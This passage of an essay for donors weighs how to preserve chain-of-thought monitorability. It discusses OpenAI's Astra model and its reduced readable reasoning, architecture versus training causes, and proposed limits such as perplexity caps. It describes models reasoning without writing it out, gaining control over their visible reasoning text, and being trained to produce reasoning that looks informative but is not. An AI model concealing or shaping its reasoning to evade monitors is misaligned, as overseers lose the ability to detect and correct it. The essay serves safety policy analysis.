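OpenAI prefers the second explanation. Its researcher Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, attributed the decline to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI also told reporters that it had not meant Astra to write less, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which increased during reinforcement learning. But that statement does not cover Astra's ability to do without written reasoning.

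The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka takes a position in between, arguing that reusing layers does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. The model may need fewer written steps, but a larger model with no loops would also need fewer.

A later study supports parts of both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability, how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the text. Models that predict text better can do more without a chain of thought, as can models with certain architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Pachocki, one of the paper's senior authors, had written in September that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture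 changes". The study is consistent with that, since several of the causes would remain if every company went back to ordinary transformers, but it also shows that architecture has some effect.

OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Another increase like the one from Sol to Astra would let a model solve problems that take about four and a half hours without writing out any reasoning. One increase is not enough to establish a trend, but donors should not assume that readable designs will stay readable for decades.

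### The case for preferring readable designs

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations wrote the 2025 position paper. It recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company might reject an architecture that hides its reasoning, or go back to an earlier version of a model if its written reasoning becomes less informative during training.

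Such a preference requires little sacrifice while ordinary transformers remain competitive. It also preserves a method that already works on the systems most likely to matter if powerful AI arrives soon. Donors with short timelines therefore have more reason to support it than donors who expect to have decades. Companies can build readable agents without giving up the product they want to sell, which isn't true of AI systems that only predict.

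The preference should not be absolute. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer while making its text slightly less reliable as evidence. A company that had promised never to train the chain of thought directly would have to forgo that safety gain. Astra may be an example of this trade-off, if its better behaviour is real and resulted from the same training that made it harder to monitor.

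Some sceptics of the policy think written reasoning will fail as a safeguard whatever companies do. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has put a version of the argument to experts on the mathematics of circuits. In their view, limiting a circuit's depth rules out little unless the limit is very low. If a few hundred layers between tokens are already enough for dangerous reasoning, making a model write an occasional word offers no real protection, and a donor who pays to preserve written reasoning will be falsely reassured.

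Other sceptics doubt that hidden reasoning has to stay hidden. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* tentatively suggests that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of equal depth, because it repeats the same calculations and so leaves researchers fewer different ones to understand. DiffusionGemma is better evidence, since Engels and colleagues translated its internal states into words. But both examples are closely related to ordinary language models, and neither shows that people could interpret a model that carried an unreadable state through a long task and had learned to use it mainly through reinforcement learning.

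These objections weaken the case for a permanent ban on latent designs more than the case for temporarily preferring written reasoning. Someone who thinks written reasoning will fail in five years can still want to keep it until then. If researchers learn to read latent reasoning, companies can adopt it at that point. Waiting keeps both options open, whereas a company that has built its products and training methods around a latent design may find it expensive to go back.

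Competition could undo this advantage. A company that gives up a large saving in computing power may lose customers to one that does not, and AI reasoning across the industry would then become less readable anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

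### Steps that help whoever is right

A donor who cannot settle the dispute can look for steps that would be useful under each view. The table gives rough judgements.

| Step | If written reasoning stays informative | If it fails whatever companies do | If researchers learn to read hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and publish monitorability | Shows which training choices preserve it | Warns companies to stop relying on it | Provides a standard for judging the new methods |
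| Report opaque serial depth before training | Helps companies avoid needless losses | Helps little | Shows which designs need the new methods most |
| Develop other kinds of monitoring | Adds a second layer of defence | Replaces the first | Is how this success would come about |
| Ban all latent designs | Protects a working safeguard | Gives up efficiency for nothing | Rules out designs that may be safe |

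Measuring and publishing monitorability does well in every column. It costs little compared with training a model, and it is how outsiders learned of Astra's decline. It can still backfire, because a company that wants a better score might train its models to write reasoning that looks more informative but isn't. Korbak and colleagues worry similarly that showing users the chain of thought could lead to complaints that pressure companies to make the text look safe. Developers should avoid training on the tests, and outside evaluators should keep some of their tests secret.

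Outside evaluators also need access to the full text of a model's reasoning. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's service for ordinary users left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries during long simulated cyberattacks.

A measurement reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI released Astra despite the results, citing the model's better behaviour and wider monitoring of its actions. It also wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI did not explain how it would define the limit. If OpenAI published a number before training its next model, the limit would be much harder to reinterpret after the results come in.

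Research on other kinds of monitoring is nearly as robust. OpenAI mentions training that encourages models to confess to misbehaviour and methods that analyse a model's internal activity. These would matter most if monitoring written reasoning failed, but a second monitor is useful even when the first one works, as long as the two tend to miss different things.

### When a limit moves the problem elsewhere

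Rules about design can fail when companies get the same result another way. A ban on loops, for instance, would still let them add more ordinary layers. According to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, new layers add more ability than repeated ones because they can store more knowledge. The ban might therefore lead to models with just as much hidden reasoning and greater ability in other respects. A limit on opaque serial depth would apply equally to loops and layers, but it would not cover changes that come from reinforcement learning.

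A more ambitious proposal has a similar weakness. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions:

Perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

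If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that was always certain and always right would score 1. An agreement could set a minimum perplexity and forbid companies from training models that score below it until they show that their safeguards are adequate.

Such a limit might help preserve readable reasoning, because OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company barred from improving its model's predictions could still reward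 the model for completing tasks. Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI, but the incentive he describes would apply to any company under the limit.

OpenAI's November study makes this objection more serious, since it found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning. The limit would slow the loss of monitorability from better prediction but speed up the loss from reinforcement learning. Suppose companies use more reinforcement learning to make up for 80% of the progress they lose under the limit. The limit then helps monitorability only if reinforcement learning does less than 1.25 times as much damage to it per unit of progress as better prediction does. Nobody has measured that ratio, so a donor cannot yet tell whether a limit on perplexity alone would make AI reasoning easier or harder to read.
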